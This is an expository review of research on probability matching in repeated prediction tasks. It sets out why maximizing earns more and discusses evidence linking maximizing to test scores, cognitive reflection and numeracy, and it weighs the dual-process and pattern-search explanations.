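# Probability matching as a reasoning error: individual differences and dual-process explanations

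## The prediction task, why maximizing wins, and whether people know it

Probability matching is the habit of predicting each outcome of a repeated uncertain event about as often as it occurs. In the classic task, a green or a red light comes on in each trial, and participants earn a small payment for each correct prediction. If green comes on 70% of the time, many people predict green on about 70% of trials and red on the other 30%. They would earn more by predicting green on every trial, a strategy psychologists call maximizing. Reports of matching go back to the early 1950s. According to Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, researchers still disagree over whether it is a sensible response to uncertainty or a mistake.

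In the early experiments, participants weren't told how often each light came on and had to infer it from the outcomes, often over hundreds of trials. In such a task, a participant who occasionally predicts the less frequent light may not be making a reasoning error, because they may be checking whether the odds have changed. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, write that rational choice theory requires people to eventually choose the better option every time, which allows for some sampling at the start.

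In a described task, the experimenter gives people the probabilities before their first prediction, for instance by showing them a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red ones. Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012) point out in *Probability matching in risky choice* that people in such a task have nothing to explore and no reason to think the odds will change between rolls. Many people still match. Described tasks are therefore the better evidence on whether matching is a failure of reasoning, because ignorance of the odds cannot explain why people match in them.

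Probability matching is different from the "matching law" in research on animal learning, which relates how often an animal chooses an option to how often that option has produced a reward. Newell and colleagues note that in the prediction task, the matching law leads to maximizing in the long run.

### Why maximizing earns more

Let *p* be the probability of the likelier outcome and *q* the share of predictions that a person gives to it. A prediction can come out right in two ways. The person predicts the likelier outcome and it occurs, which has probability *qp*, or the person predicts the other outcome and that one occurs, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). Expected accuracy is the sum:

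*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)

The right-hand form shows that when *p* exceeds one half, accuracy rises linearly with *q*, because 2*p* − 1 is positive. The best value of *q* is therefore 1. A maximizer is right with probability *p*. A matcher sets *q* equal to *p* and is right with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 58% for the 70% light.

The gap in expected accuracy between the two strategies is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). It is widest when *p* is 0.75, where it is only one prediction in eight, so a matcher could easily fail to notice the loss in a short game.

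Suppose a die with four red faces and two green ones is rolled 60 times, and each correct prediction earns $1. A person who always predicts red earns $40 on average. A matcher predicts red 40 times and green 20 times, earning an average of $26.67 from the red predictions and $6.67 from the green ones, for a total of $33.33. Each green prediction lowers average earnings by a third of a dollar because it has a one-third chance of being correct instead of two-thirds.

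A shuffled deck makes matching look better. Suppose that ten cards lie face down, seven marked "a" and three marked "b", and that the player must predict all ten before anyone turns a card over. Predicting "a" throughout always gets exactly seven right. A matcher picks three positions for "b", and the score depends on how many of the three real "b" cards lie there. There are 120 equally likely ways for the "b" cards to fall:

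| "b" cards located | Correct predictions | Cases out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 35 |
| 1 | 6 | 63 |
| 2 | 8 | 21 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 |

Matching averages 5.8 correct predictions, compared with seven for maximizing. But in 22 of the 120 cases, about 18%, the matcher scores eight or ten and beats the maximizer. Matching is also the only strategy that can produce a perfect score, because perfect predictions must include seven "a"s and three "b"s. That probably accounts for some of its appeal, as the player pictures getting everything right and overlooks the 98 cases in which matching does worse.

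### Stochastic dominance and what it assumes

Matching also violates stochastic dominance, the principle that a higher chance of a prize is better than a lower chance of the same prize. This principle is more basic than the pursuit of a high average. Anyone who predicts red when green has a 70% probability takes a 30% chance of a payment over a 70% chance of the same payment. Rubinstein (2002), in *Irrational diversification in multiple decision problems*, illustrates this with five spins of a roulette wheel on which 60% of the slots are red and 40% are white, with $1 for each correct guess. Changing one guess from white to red raises the chance of winning that dollar from 0.4 to 0.6 and does not affect the chances of winning the other four. Changing every white guess to red gives the best chance of winning at least one dollar, at least two, and so on up to five. Cautious and reckless players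 alike should therefore prefer five reds, so a taste for risk cannot justify matching here.

The deck is an odd case by this standard because its fixed make-up ties the cards together. On each card, "a" is still the better bet, but a player who cared only about scoring eight or more would have a reason to predict a "b" somewhere. A single "b" would serve that player better than three, giving a 30% chance of scoring eight. That reason disappears with ten rolls of a die that has seven "a" faces, where the maximizer has a 2.8% chance of ten correct predictions and the matcher about 0.2%.

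The argument for maximizing assumes that the trials are independent, that the probabilities stay fixed, and that the player wants to earn as much as possible. Without independence, the argument can fail completely. If the lights followed a repeating order, a person who had worked it out would predict every trial correctly. That person would also predict each color exactly as often as it appeared, as Koehler and James (2009) point out in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*. If the probabilities drifted, green might stop being the likelier color, and occasionally trying red could be worth the risk of a wrong prediction.

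The assumption about the player's aim is harder to check, because some people may like variety. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave subjects the same choice twenty times at once, in both games and individual decisions. A sizable fraction mixed their answers in both settings, even where one option stochastically dominated. But most models that explain mixing as a preference could not account for the results, which makes it harder to attribute matching to a taste for variety.

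### The dual-process account

One explanation for why people who know the odds give up money in this way comes from a general view of thinking called the dual-process account. Koehler and James distinguish intuitive processes, which are fast, effortless, unintentional and outside awareness, from deliberative ones, which are slow, effortful and conscious. In the version they take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, intuition produces a first answer and deliberation monitors it imperfectly, sometimes correcting it but often letting it through.

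On this view, many errors of judgment come from attribute substitution, in which a person who faces a hard question answers an easier one without noticing the switch. For example, someone who wants to know whether a candidate would make a good mayor may instead judge how confident the candidate looks. The person senses nothing wrong because they have answered the easier question reasonably.

People may fail to correct an intuitive answer because they hardly deliberate, or because they deliberate and still don't think of anything better. In the prediction task, both failures would lead to matching if matching is the intuitive answer. That assumption needs separate evidence, because the general account is equally compatible with people matching after careful thought or maximizing without thinking. Koehler and James take both possibilities seriously.

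They also suggest that a matcher's reaction to the argument for maximizing can roughly indicate whether matching was a mistake or a considered choice. Some people might defend their choice, given how they understood the task, while others might immediately see that they had made a mistake.

### What students understand

The arithmetic is easy to follow once explained. Gal and Baron (1996), in *Understanding repeated simple choices*, examined how well students grasp it without an explanation. Their problems involved repeated bets on two events of unequal probability, such as the colors of a die with four red faces and two green ones. Students generated their own strategies or evaluated several alternatives, including betting on the likelier event every time, betting on it almost every time, and matching.

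Almost half of the college students did not generate or rank the strategies in line with their expected value. High-school students departed further from expected value. The students showed similar misunderstandings when they made choices over real repeated trials, so the hypothetical wording of the other problems does not explain them. Gal and Baron also found large gender differences in both the strategies and the relevant computational skills.

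The students who understood the best strategy usually had not calculated anything. They reasoned that each roll is independent of the others, that red is more likely on this roll, and that the same will be true of the next one. This reasoning is shorter than the formula and requires no expected values, so a person who is poor at computing odds can still see why maximizing wins.

Knowing about independence was not always enough, however. Some students understood the concept and failed to apply it, because they thought that intuition could override it, or that outcomes would balance out locally. The second belief is close to the gambler's fallacy, the idea that after a run of one outcome the other becomes more likely, although the trials are independent. A person who holds it will predict green after a string of reds, because green seems due. Enough predictions of that sort would produce something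 like matching in a person who never set out to match. (The same belief would be perfectly correct for the deck if the dealer turned each card over before the next prediction, since every "a" that appears leaves fewer behind.)

It is hard to say how common the fallacy is outside such studies. Farmer and Warren point out that the laboratory evidence for it among people who are not problem gamblers is mostly indirect. When people make up random sequences, they tend to alternate too often, and researchers have inferred the belief from this without establishing that people endorse it.

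Gal and Baron found that few of their subjects preferred strict matching, which does not fit the usual picture well. Their separate report on the same kind of task, *Understanding repeated choices under uncertainty*, put the figure at only 5%, while up to half of the college students did not fully understand how the strategies compared. So most of the misunderstanding was not a belief that predictions should copy the probabilities exactly.

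The response options affect who is counted as a matcher. When the options include predicting the more common color "almost every time", people who vaguely feel that they should sometimes predict the rarer color can choose that instead of matching. When they make ten predictions, the same feeling may lead them to predict seven greens and three reds, and the researcher will record them as matchers. A count of matchers in a free prediction task therefore combines people with quite different ideas.

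Secondary sources disagree about how many subjects chose the best strategy in Gal and Baron's study. Rubinstein reports that 60 to 75% picked it from a list of four, but psychologists who later reused the die problem to study test scores cite the same paper as showing that roughly two thirds of college students failed to maximize. The higher figure could still be consistent with the finding that almost half ranked the strategies wrongly, because picking the best one is easier than ranking them all.

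The number of people who appear to know that maximizing is better also depends on whether they must come up with a strategy themselves or only compare strategies described to them. Koehler and James paid students 50 cents for each correct guess about the color of marbles drawn from a bag. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 matched exactly and only 14 maximized. Afterwards the researchers described both strategies and asked which would earn more, and 50 students ranked maximizing higher.

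The story around the problem can also change how many people maximize. Rubinstein asked economics students to guess the colors of five cards from a deck in which green, at 36%, was the most common of four colors. In two classes, 42% and 38% guessed green all five times, and about 30% matched. He gave another class the same percentages as the shares of messengers using each of four gates at a shopping center, and asked where to install a single camera on each of five days. In that class, 70% chose the busiest gate every day. None of these students won money for their answers, but all had taken at least a basic statistics course, so a lack of schooling is unlikely to explain the poor results with the cards.

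Three explanations could account for such results. People may misunderstand the problem, and so fail to see that maximizing yields more correct predictions even when shown both strategies. They may follow an unchecked intuition, but would recognize the better strategy if it came to mind. Or they may match because they are searching for a pattern in the sequence that would let them predict every outcome.

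## Do people with higher test scores maximize more?

If people match because they misunderstand the problem, those who reason well should match less often. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found that people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to maximize. Seven other studies in the paper found that a large number of thinking biases were unrelated to cognitive ability, including well-known ones such as the framing effect, in which people's choices change with the wording of a problem.

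The two psychologists had already found this link in 2003, and they used it to answer theorists who defend matching. Psychologists such as Gerd Gigerenzer have argued that many apparent errors in reasoning experiments are responses that suit the conditions people normally face. If so, researchers may be judging people by the wrong standard.

Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, describe an evolutionary version of this defense, which Brennan and Lo had proposed earlier. Suppose that in 70% of years, animals that choose action *a* have three offspring and those that choose *b* have none, while in the other 30% the results are reversed. An animal that always chooses *a* has 2.1 offspring on average, compared with 1.74 for one that chooses *a* 70% of the time. But if the whole population always chooses *a*, it dies out in the first bad year. If a share *f* of the population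 chooses *a*, its numbers multiply by 3*f* in a good year and by 3(1 − *f*) in a bad one. Its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these multipliers:

0.7 log(3*f*) + 0.3 log(3(1 − *f*))

This is largest when *f* is 0.7, so the population that matches eventually outgrows the others. The result depends on a bad year affecting everyone who made the same choice. In a laboratory game, one player's wrong prediction doesn't harm anyone else. Lo and colleagues suggest that people apply a habit to the game that evolved where risks were shared.

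Luthra and Todd (2019) offer another defense of matching in *Role of Working Memory on Strategy Use in the Probability Learning Task*. They note that outside the laboratory, probabilities change and recent events are often a good guide to the next one. A person who relies on recent outcomes will tend to match in the prediction task, where the probabilities are fixed and the trials are independent. Luthra and Todd think it hasty to call this a lapse in judgment.

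The 2003 argument was that such debates should consider who gives which answer. If matching were the smart response, it would be odd for the people with the most reasoning ability to avoid it. They should match less often, though, if matching is a shortcut people take because they can't see anything better. This could be true even if maximizing is easy to compute, because people with more reasoning ability may see its advantage more easily. Many of Gal and Baron's students missed that advantage, but those who saw it usually hadn't calculated anything.

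### The die and the cards

The evidence came from three experiments with undergraduates at an American state university. The students reported their scores on the SAT, a college admission test that correlates strongly with general intelligence. In the first two experiments, they read a version of Gal and Baron's die problem with 60 rolls and picked which of five strategies they thought was best. The options were maximizing, matching, and three strategies that involved switching colors by intuition or after runs of one color, much as people do when they commit the gambler's fallacy.

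In the third experiment, 422 students wrote down predictions for all ten cards in a shuffled deck of seven "a"s and three "b"s. The researchers left out 25 who neither matched nor maximized. All the winnings in these problems were imaginary.

The last column of the table divides the gap in mean SAT scores by the standard deviation of scores in the whole sample.

| Task | Students | Maximized | Matched | Mean SAT of maximizers | Mean SAT of matchers | Gap in standard deviations |
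|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die, first experiment | 445 | 34% | 38% | 1,215 | 1,161 | 0.52 |
| Die, second experiment | 715 | 39% | 36% | 1,196 | 1,152 | 0.42 |
| Ten cards | 397 | 34% | 66% | 1,202 | 1,163 | 0.37 |

The gap was statistically significant each time but modest. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen maximizer would outscore a randomly chosen matcher about 60 to 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Matchers had about the same SAT scores as students who chose one of the three switching strategies, which were based on runs or intuition.

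Few students can have been matching because of a slight ambiguity in the card task. Students who imagined seeing each card before predicting the next might reasonably have switched to "b" late in the deck, but "a" is always the better bet for the first four cards, even for them. Students predicted "b" most often for the third card (34%), and the link with SAT scores was much the same for the first four cards alone.

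In the second experiment, the researchers also asked students how strongly they agreed with seven statements about the die, on a scale from 1 to 6. More than 95% of each group agreed that red was the more likely color on any one roll, and more than 70% agreed that the rolls were independent. Most matchers held both beliefs, though less firmly than maximizers did.

The groups differed more over how to use these facts. One statement was that because two thirds of the rolls will be red in the long run, one should predict red on two thirds of them. Matchers gave it an average rating of 4.6, compared with 3.1 for maximizers. Matchers were also less ready to reject the idea that green becomes more likely after a long run of red (3.2 compared with 2.3). They agreed more that their method could gain more at a higher risk, although matching on a die lowers both the average score and the chance of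 a high score.

So many matchers seem to have accepted the premises of the argument for maximizing without drawing its conclusion. But the students answered these questions after choosing a strategy, so some of their answers may have been attempts to justify that choice.

Courses in mathematics and statistics made no visible difference to whether students maximized. The researchers scored each student from 0 to 4 for courses taken at school and university, and maximizers and matchers had nearly the same average in all three experiments. They had also taken similar numbers of university statistics courses. Formal training in probability therefore probably wasn't what helped the abler students see the advantage of maximizing.

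Men maximized more often than women, as Gal and Baron had also found. In the first experiment, 54% of men and 27% of women maximized, compared with 60% and 33% in the second and 41% and 28% in the third. SAT scores accounted for only part of the difference, and the researchers took no position on its cause. In both die experiments, matching was the most common choice only among women, which complicates the researchers' description of matching as the usual response.

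### Cognitive reflection and numeracy

The SAT measures how well people reason when they are trying their best. The dual-process account is also concerned with whether they check an answer that already seems right. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, aims to measure this tendency with three short problems. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people must work out the price of the ball. Many immediately answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

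With a third colleague, the two psychologists later gave the CRT to 346 people, along with 15 reasoning problems that included the die problem. More than half the participants got all three CRT problems wrong. CRT scores correlated .42 with the number of reasoning problems people answered correctly. The scores still explained 8% of the variation in that number after the researchers accounted for intelligence, executive functions such as the ability to suppress a response, and self-reported thinking styles. The researchers concluded that the CRT measures a tendency to settle for the first answer, which intelligence tests largely do not measure.

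That result is weak evidence about matching in particular, because the die problem was only one of the 15 and performance on the problems was only loosely related. Koehler and James provide more direct evidence. They found a correlation of .40 between CRT scores and maximizing.

Even a direct correlation has more than one possible explanation, because people may also fail the CRT because they lack numeric skill. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making*, tried to separate this skill from the tendency to check intuitions. They found that numeric ability explained why the CRT predicted better decisions, and that the tendency to check added no predictive power. In their view, a correlation with the CRT is not enough to show that people decided well by overriding an intuition. A link between the CRT and maximizing may likewise reflect numeric ability.

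Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024), in *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, directly tested numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In their first study, 172 students predicted six rolls of the die one at a time, without seeing the results. Only 20% maximized, while 57% matched. In the more numerate half of the sample, 28 of 86 students maximized, compared with 6 of 86 in the other half. Adding scores on the ACT, another college admission test, to numeracy scores did not significantly improve predictions of who maximized. But the two scores overlapped considerably, so the study can't cleanly separate numeracy from general ability.

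In the second study, 376 students at two universities saw all six rolls on a single page. This time 47% maximized, including 73% of the more numerate students and 23% of the less numerate ones. The argument for maximizing requires no arithmetic, so the gap may arise because people who do well on numeracy tests are more comfortable with ideas such as independence.

In both of Corser and colleagues' studies, people who took longer on the matching problem maximized less, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The correlations between response time and maximizing were −.33 and −.23, and the relation held after they accounted for numeracy. In the first study, they also asked students which of two trays of marbles gave the better chance of drawing a winning one. Slower students did better on that task across the full set of trials.

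Their explanation is that comparing the trays takes calculation, whereas a student who understands that the rolls are independent can solve the die problem with one decision. Someone who tries to reproduce the proportions has to make six decisions. This is plausible, but it also means the short response times don't show that maximizing was these students' first thought. Choosing red six times takes less time than deciding where to put the greens, even for a student who first considered a mixture.

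### Contrary results from learning tasks

In all of these experiments, students knew the probabilities before they chose. The evidence from learning tasks is less consistent, and some of it suggests the opposite. Lo and colleagues asked participants to guess which of two film stars' pictures would appear on each of 200 trials. One picture appeared 70% of the time, but participants had to discover this for themselves. The researchers analyzed data from 75 people, after excluding seven who did poorly on a simple attention check.

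Participants who had taken classes in probability and statistics guessed the less frequent picture more often than those who hadn't. So did participants who said they had found a pattern, although the order was random. The researchers had expected training to have the opposite effect, and they suggest that these people may have been trying to "beat the game."

This finding is weaker evidence against the argument from ability than it first appears, because having taken a class is not the same as having a high test score, and only test scores were related to maximizing in the die and card experiments. In a learning task, people with some statistical knowledge might also think of more ways the sequence could be generated, and spend more trials testing them.

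The statistical evidence is also rather thin. The analysis uses 11,250 guesses, but one person's guesses tend to resemble each other. The researchers' own estimate of that resemblance implies that the data carry about as much information as 660 independent guesses. Their main correction allows only for resemblance between guesses up to 11 trials apart, so the result about classes is probably less certain than it looks. They repeated the analysis with a correction covering all 150 trials they used, but report only that their main finding, about the effect of different payoffs, remained significant.

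Studies of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and use it, also conflict. Kareev, Lieberman and Lev found that people with lower short-term memory capacity were better at detecting a correlation. They thought that such people relied on small samples, in which correlations tend to look stronger than they are. Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp (2006), in *Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations*, considered another explanation, that people with less capacity make simpler predictions. People with more capacity may explore too much, perhaps because they are searching for patterns. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) discuss this search as a cause of matching in *The smart potential behind probability matching*. But the advantage of low capacity seems fragile, because researchers who tested for it in two further experiments found it in only one.

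Luthra and Todd found the opposite relation in an ordinary learning task with two light bulbs. Among 123 students, those with greater working memory chose the likelier bulb more often. The correlations were small, ranging from .09 to .20 across four memory tests, and only two were statistically significant. Luthra and Todd note that the studies with contrary results used a correlation-detection task, in which people must estimate two probabilities instead of one. Those studies are therefore weak evidence about whether greater working memory leads people to match when they have only one probability to learn.

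### Does it follow that maximizing is correct?

In described tasks, the link between ability and maximizing looks fairly secure. The SAT scores were self-reported, which is a weakness, but the reported averages were within ten points of the university's own figure. Random reporting errors would tend to shrink the gap between maximizers and matchers, and misreporting would create a gap only if maximizers exaggerated their scores more than matchers did. Corser and colleagues also found the relation using numeracy tests they administered themselves.

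The narrow sample is harder to dismiss. Most of the students in the die and card experiments were in their first or second year, and almost 90% were white. Because students at one university tend to have similar scores, the link between test scores and maximizing might be stronger in the wider population. But it could also differ among people who have never studied probability. Gal and Baron found that nearly all of a small group of sixth- and ninth-graders matched.

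A more basic objection is that no correlation can establish what people ought to do. Able people can share a mistake, and they may be better at guessing which answer an examiner wants. The two psychologists who made the argument from ability reply that as people understand a problem more deeply, they tend to accept the sound principles that apply to it, which they call the understanding/acceptance principle. If so, the choices of people who understand the problem best are some evidence about which principle is sound, much as agreement among experts is for a theory.

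This reply also depends on the assumption that people with higher test scores understand this particular problem better. The belief questionnaire gives that assumption some support. Students with higher SAT scores agreed more strongly that the rolls were independent and more readily rejected the idea that green is due after a run of reds. Both answers concern how dice work, so researchers can check them without first assuming that maximizing is correct.

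This evidence doesn't refute the evolutionary defense, which doesn't depend on matching earning more in the game. In Brennan and Lo's model, individuals who match have fewer offspring on average, but the population benefits. A habit that evolved this way could still cost a student money. The two psychologists made a similar distinction when they called matching evolutionarily rational and maximizing instrumentally rational, meaning that maximizing best serves the person's own goals.

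Students given the die problem were told to assume that they wanted to make as much money as possible, so the instrumental standard applies there. By that standard, maximizing is better because it stochastically dominates matching, and this would be true even if every able student matched. The test scores are evidence against a narrower claim, that matchers have noticed some merit in their strategy that maximizers overlook.

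## Unchecked intuition or a search for patterns?

A link with test scores doesn't explain how people who know the odds come to predict seven greens and three reds. Koehler and James propose a mechanism they call expectation matching. It starts when people hear that a die with seven green faces and three red ones will be rolled ten times. Most adults immediately expect about seven greens and three reds, which would be the best answer if the experimenter had asked how often each color would come up.

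But the experimenter has asked how to bet, which is a harder question than how many greens to expect. On this account, people use attribute substitution, answering the question of how many greens to predict with the number they expect. Both answers are pairs of numbers that add up to ten, which probably makes the switch easy to miss. Unless they think of maximizing when they deliberate, they plan to predict green seven times out of ten.

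The exact odds help people forecast the series, but a maximizer only needs to know which color is more likely. On this account, the extra information misleads people about how to bet.

### Ten games or one

If an expectation about the whole series causes matching, people should match less when they don't think of their predictions as a series. Koehler and James tested this in three experiments with students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The students predicted ten events, each with a 70% chance of one outcome and a 30% chance of the other. They won no real money and saw no results.

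In the first experiment, some students played ten different games, such as drawing a ball from a bingo cage, spinning a wheel of fortune and rolling a die. They knew that the odds were the same in every game. The others played one of these games ten times. The second experiment used only dice and compared ten rolls of one die with single rolls of ten dice that had different markings. In the third, everyone predicted ten rolls of the same die. Before predicting, one group said how many times they expected each color in ten rolls, and the other said which color was more likely on any single roll.

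| Experiment | Condition | Matched exactly | Maximized |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One game, ten times | 38% | 44% |
| First | Ten different games | 3% | 70% |
| Second | One die, ten rolls | 18% | 56% |
| Second | Ten different dice | 3% | 76% |
| Third | Question about all ten rolls | 61% | 20% |
| Third | Question about a single roll | 38% | 48% |

The first result is striking because the two versions were mathematically identical. The students had no results to study, so they can't have been testing theories about the order of outcomes. The gambler's fallacy is harder to rule out. Someone who thinks outcomes balance out would expect a red from the same die eventually, but has less reason to expect a wheel of fortune to make up for a run of green balls.

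The third experiment avoids this difficulty by using the same die throughout, but it lacked a control group that answered neither question. One question may therefore have encouraged matching, the other may have discouraged it, or both may have happened. Asking which color is more likely on a single roll also nearly reveals the argument for maximizing. None of the experiments can show whether students formed no expectation for the series or formed one and didn't apply it.

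### The case for pattern search

On the rival account, matchers try out possible patterns because they doubt that the sequence is random or hope to beat the 70% accuracy that maximizing offers. Their predictions come close to matching without their planning any proportions, just as the predictions of someone who had found a real pattern would. Even someone who knew that maximizing is best for a random sequence might search this way.

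Gaissmaier and Schooler found that searching for patterns can help. Their participants predicted a random sequence in the first half of the task and one with a repeating pattern in the second. People who had matched in the first half were more likely to find and exploit the pattern than people who had maximized. A person who always predicts the more likely outcome gains nothing from a pattern.

Not all of the matchers were searching for patterns, however. Some followed a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, repeating a prediction after it proved correct and switching after it proved wrong. With two outcomes, this means predicting whatever came up last. If green comes up on 70% of trials, someone following the rule will predict green on about 70% of trials, even without knowing the odds. The rule can't explain matching in tasks where people are told the odds and see no results.

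People expect random sequences to alternate more than they really do. Wolford and colleagues (2004) made outcomes alternate more often, so that the sequence looked more random although it was less so, and participants maximized more. Koehler and James consider this the strongest evidence for pattern search, because Wolford's team changed the sequence instead of comparing matchers with maximizers.

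Koehler and James still doubt that searching for patterns causes matching. The correct color appears after every prediction, so a person could predict green each time while watching for a pattern. Matching might even cause the search. Someone who has settled on seven greens and three reds still has to decide where to put the reds, and may look for a pattern to guide those choices. If the sequence then looks random, they may reconsider the plan and discover maximizing. Koehler and James admit that they devised this explanation after the fact and that nobody has tested it.

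In *Maximizing as satisficing*, Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell also found a weaker link between matching and finding patterns. They gave a similar task to 81 individuals and 27 groups of three. Half of the trials were random, and in the other half the same 12 outcomes repeated 24 times. Participants whose choices in the random half were closest to exact matching were not significantly better at finding the pattern. The most successful participants tended to have chosen the likelier outcome on about 70 to 90% of the random trials, but this relation accounted for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy. Varying one's predictions therefore seems to go with finding patterns, but exact matching has no special advantage.

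The researchers also recorded what the groups said. All 27 analyzed the outcomes for a pattern, and 25 explicitly raised the possibility that one existed. Only one group proposed copying the frequencies of the outcomes. People can use expectation matching without putting it into words, but three people who had to agree on each prediction would probably have mentioned it more often if they were using it. This is probably the best evidence that pattern search matters in learning tasks. However, the task invited groups to search, because nobody had told them whether there was a pattern, and in one half there was.

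Suspecting a pattern didn't stop groups from maximizing, either. Groups that maximized mentioned a possible pattern about as often as groups that found the pattern. Nine groups said that any pattern would be too complex or too much work to find, and seven pointed out that always choosing the same outcome would save time or effort. The researchers call this "maximizing as satisficing", meaning that people settle for a strategy that is good enough.

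### Taking the patterns away

If people match because they are looking for patterns, they should match less when there are none to find or use. Koehler and James tested this in the marble experiment in which 46 of 120 students matched exactly and 14 maximized. Half of the students watched 40 marbles, 30 green and 10 red, come out of a bag one at a time. The others learned only the totals, so they had no sequence to examine.

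The students then made 20 paid guesses about further draws. Within each half, some guessed one marble at a time, without learning whether they were right. The others only stated how many of their 20 guesses would be green and how many red, so they couldn't have used a pattern even if they had believed in one. The design therefore removed access to patterns in the learning stage, the response stage, both or neither.

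Students differed a little in how many green marbles they thought the bag contained, so the researchers scored each one against their own estimate:

(*C* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Here *C* is the share of a student's guesses that were green, and *E* is the student's estimate of the share of green marbles. Exact matching scores 0 and maximizing scores 1. The average score was 0.12, and removing patterns in either way, or in both ways together, made no significant difference.

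In a second study, 121 students knew the full contents of the bag and guessed for imaginary money. Again 46 matched exactly, while 11 maximized. The average score was almost zero. Exact matching was most common among students with no access to patterns at either stage (24 students, compared with 3, 14 and 5 in the other conditions). This is the opposite of what the pattern-search explanation predicts, although it may be partly because writing down "15 and 5" is much easier than arriving at those totals over 20 separate guesses.

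These results count against explaining probability matching as a search for patterns that people would drop when it cannot help. They are weaker evidence against explaining it as a habit that people acquire where patterns are common and then apply everywhere. Gaissmaier and Schooler's participants kept searching through hundreds of random outcomes, so the habit may be hard to break. But students who never saw a sequence had nothing to search. If they varied their guesses out of habit, that habit is hard to distinguish from an unchecked intuition.

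The experiments also provide little evidence about long learning tasks. The students saw 40 outcomes at most and got no feedback on their guesses, so they had much less opportunity to develop and test theories than people who make hundreds of predictions.

### Keeping the mind busy

The intuition account also has a serious problem. If matching comes to mind first and deliberation corrects it, people who are busy with something else should match more. Wolford and colleagues found the opposite. Participants who had to remember the last three digits on the screen while making predictions maximized more than those who only made predictions. A visual task had no such effect. The researchers concluded that remembering the digits occupied the verbal memory people need to search for patterns.

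Otto and colleagues (2011) found no difference between people with and without a second task. McMahon and Scheel (2010) tried to hamper deliberation by lowering people's blood glucose, which led to more maximizing. This result is relevant only if deliberation depends on glucose in this way.

Wolford's experiment had only ten people per condition. Schulze, James and colleagues (2019), in *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load*, repeated it with 162 students in Australia and Canada, following a plan they had published in advance. In the last 100 of 500 trials, the digit task made no significant difference to how often students chose the likelier outcome. The estimated effect was a decrease in maximizing of about a tenth of a standard deviation, whereas the original experiment had suggested an increase of more than one. The data were about four times as likely if the task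 had no effect as if it had one.

This removes one of the main supports for pattern search. It doesn't rescue the intuition account, which predicts more matching under load.

Koehler and James reply that matching may be easy to think of but laborious to carry out. A matcher has to keep track of how often they have chosen each color, while a maximizer can press the same key every time. Mental load might therefore make people less likely to think of maximizing but also less able to keep up matching, and the two effects could cancel out. The link that Corser and colleagues found between quick answers and maximizing may have a similar explanation. This reply is reasonable, but the account then fits the results whether load increases matching, decreases it or has no effect. Testing the account requires separating thinking of a strategy from carrying it out.

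Schulze and Newell (2016), in *Taking the easy way out*, changed what the keys did. For half of their 100 participants, each key always stood for the same color. For the others, the colors switched keys on 30% of trials, which was also how often the less frequent color came up. In this second group, a person who kept pressing one key would match, while a maximizer had to check the screen each time. Half of each group also had to remember digits.

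People chose the likelier color on 78% of trials when the keys stayed fixed and on 70% when they changed. Remembering digits had no significant overall effect. But among people who had to remember digits, 10 of 25 maximized in the last 100 trials with fixed keys, compared with 2 of 25 with changing keys. Among people who didn't have to remember digits, 7 of 25 maximized in each key condition. So when people are busy, maximizing seems to depend partly on how easy it is to carry out.

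The changing keys also made the odds harder to learn, which could have produced the same result. So in a second experiment, everyone learned the odds over 100 trials before the digit task began, then made another 100 predictions without feedback. Among people with digits to remember, 9 of 25 maximized with fixed keys and 2 of 25 with changing keys. Without the digits, 3 of 25 maximized in each case. People still learned the odds slightly less well when the keys changed, so the second experiment did not fully remove this problem.

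This supports half of Koehler and James's reply. The other half implies that busy people should match more when matching takes no effort, but they did not. In both experiments, about as many people matched when the keys changed as when they stayed fixed. However, matching may not have been effortless for them, because they apparently didn't recognize that they could match by pressing a single key. Only one busy participant with changing keys did this throughout several blocks of trials, while the other matchers chose when to predict the rarer color.

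A described task would be a better test, because people would have nothing to learn. Schulze and Newell tried one with dice in preliminary experiments. They again found no effect of mental load, and the effect of the changing keys was much weaker. They think so many people may maximize in such tasks that neither effect can show clearly. The intuition account's prediction about mental load is therefore still unconfirmed, even in the kind of task that suits the account best.

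### Maximizing without deliberation

Another complication is that people may come to maximize without working anything out. If green comes up 70% of the time, predictions of green are rewarded more than twice as often as predictions of red, so anyone who tends to repeat rewarded predictions will drift toward green. Koehler and James regard this reward learning as intuitive too, but unlike expectation matching, it requires feedback.

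The best evidence for reward learning comes from Newell and Rakow (2007), who told people the odds before they made any predictions. People who then saw the result of each prediction moved further toward maximizing than people who didn't, even though both groups already knew the odds. Other studies found that people who only watch outcomes without predicting them don't improve, which also fits reward learning. In a long task with feedback, mental load could therefore suppress deliberation while people still learn to maximize through reward.

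Reward learning might also explain why very young children often maximize, even when they can't say which outcome is more common. A child who can't yet turn odds into an expected number of greens can't match that number. Matching would then be most common among people who form the expectation easily but don't reliably correct it. The few sixth- and ninth-graders in Gal and Baron's study, nearly all of whom matched, would fit this pattern. However, this explanation is hard to test with age differences, since it can account for both more and less matching with age.

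Studies of animals also show that maximizing doesn't require an understanding of probability. Monkeys and rats tend to maximize, although early experiments reported matching in pigeons, fish and cockroaches. Methods differ so much between species that comparisons are difficult, so Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, gave very similar tasks to people and Guinea baboons. Both chose between two shapes that were rewarded 70% and 30% of the time, or among three that were rewarded 70%, 15% and 15% of the time.

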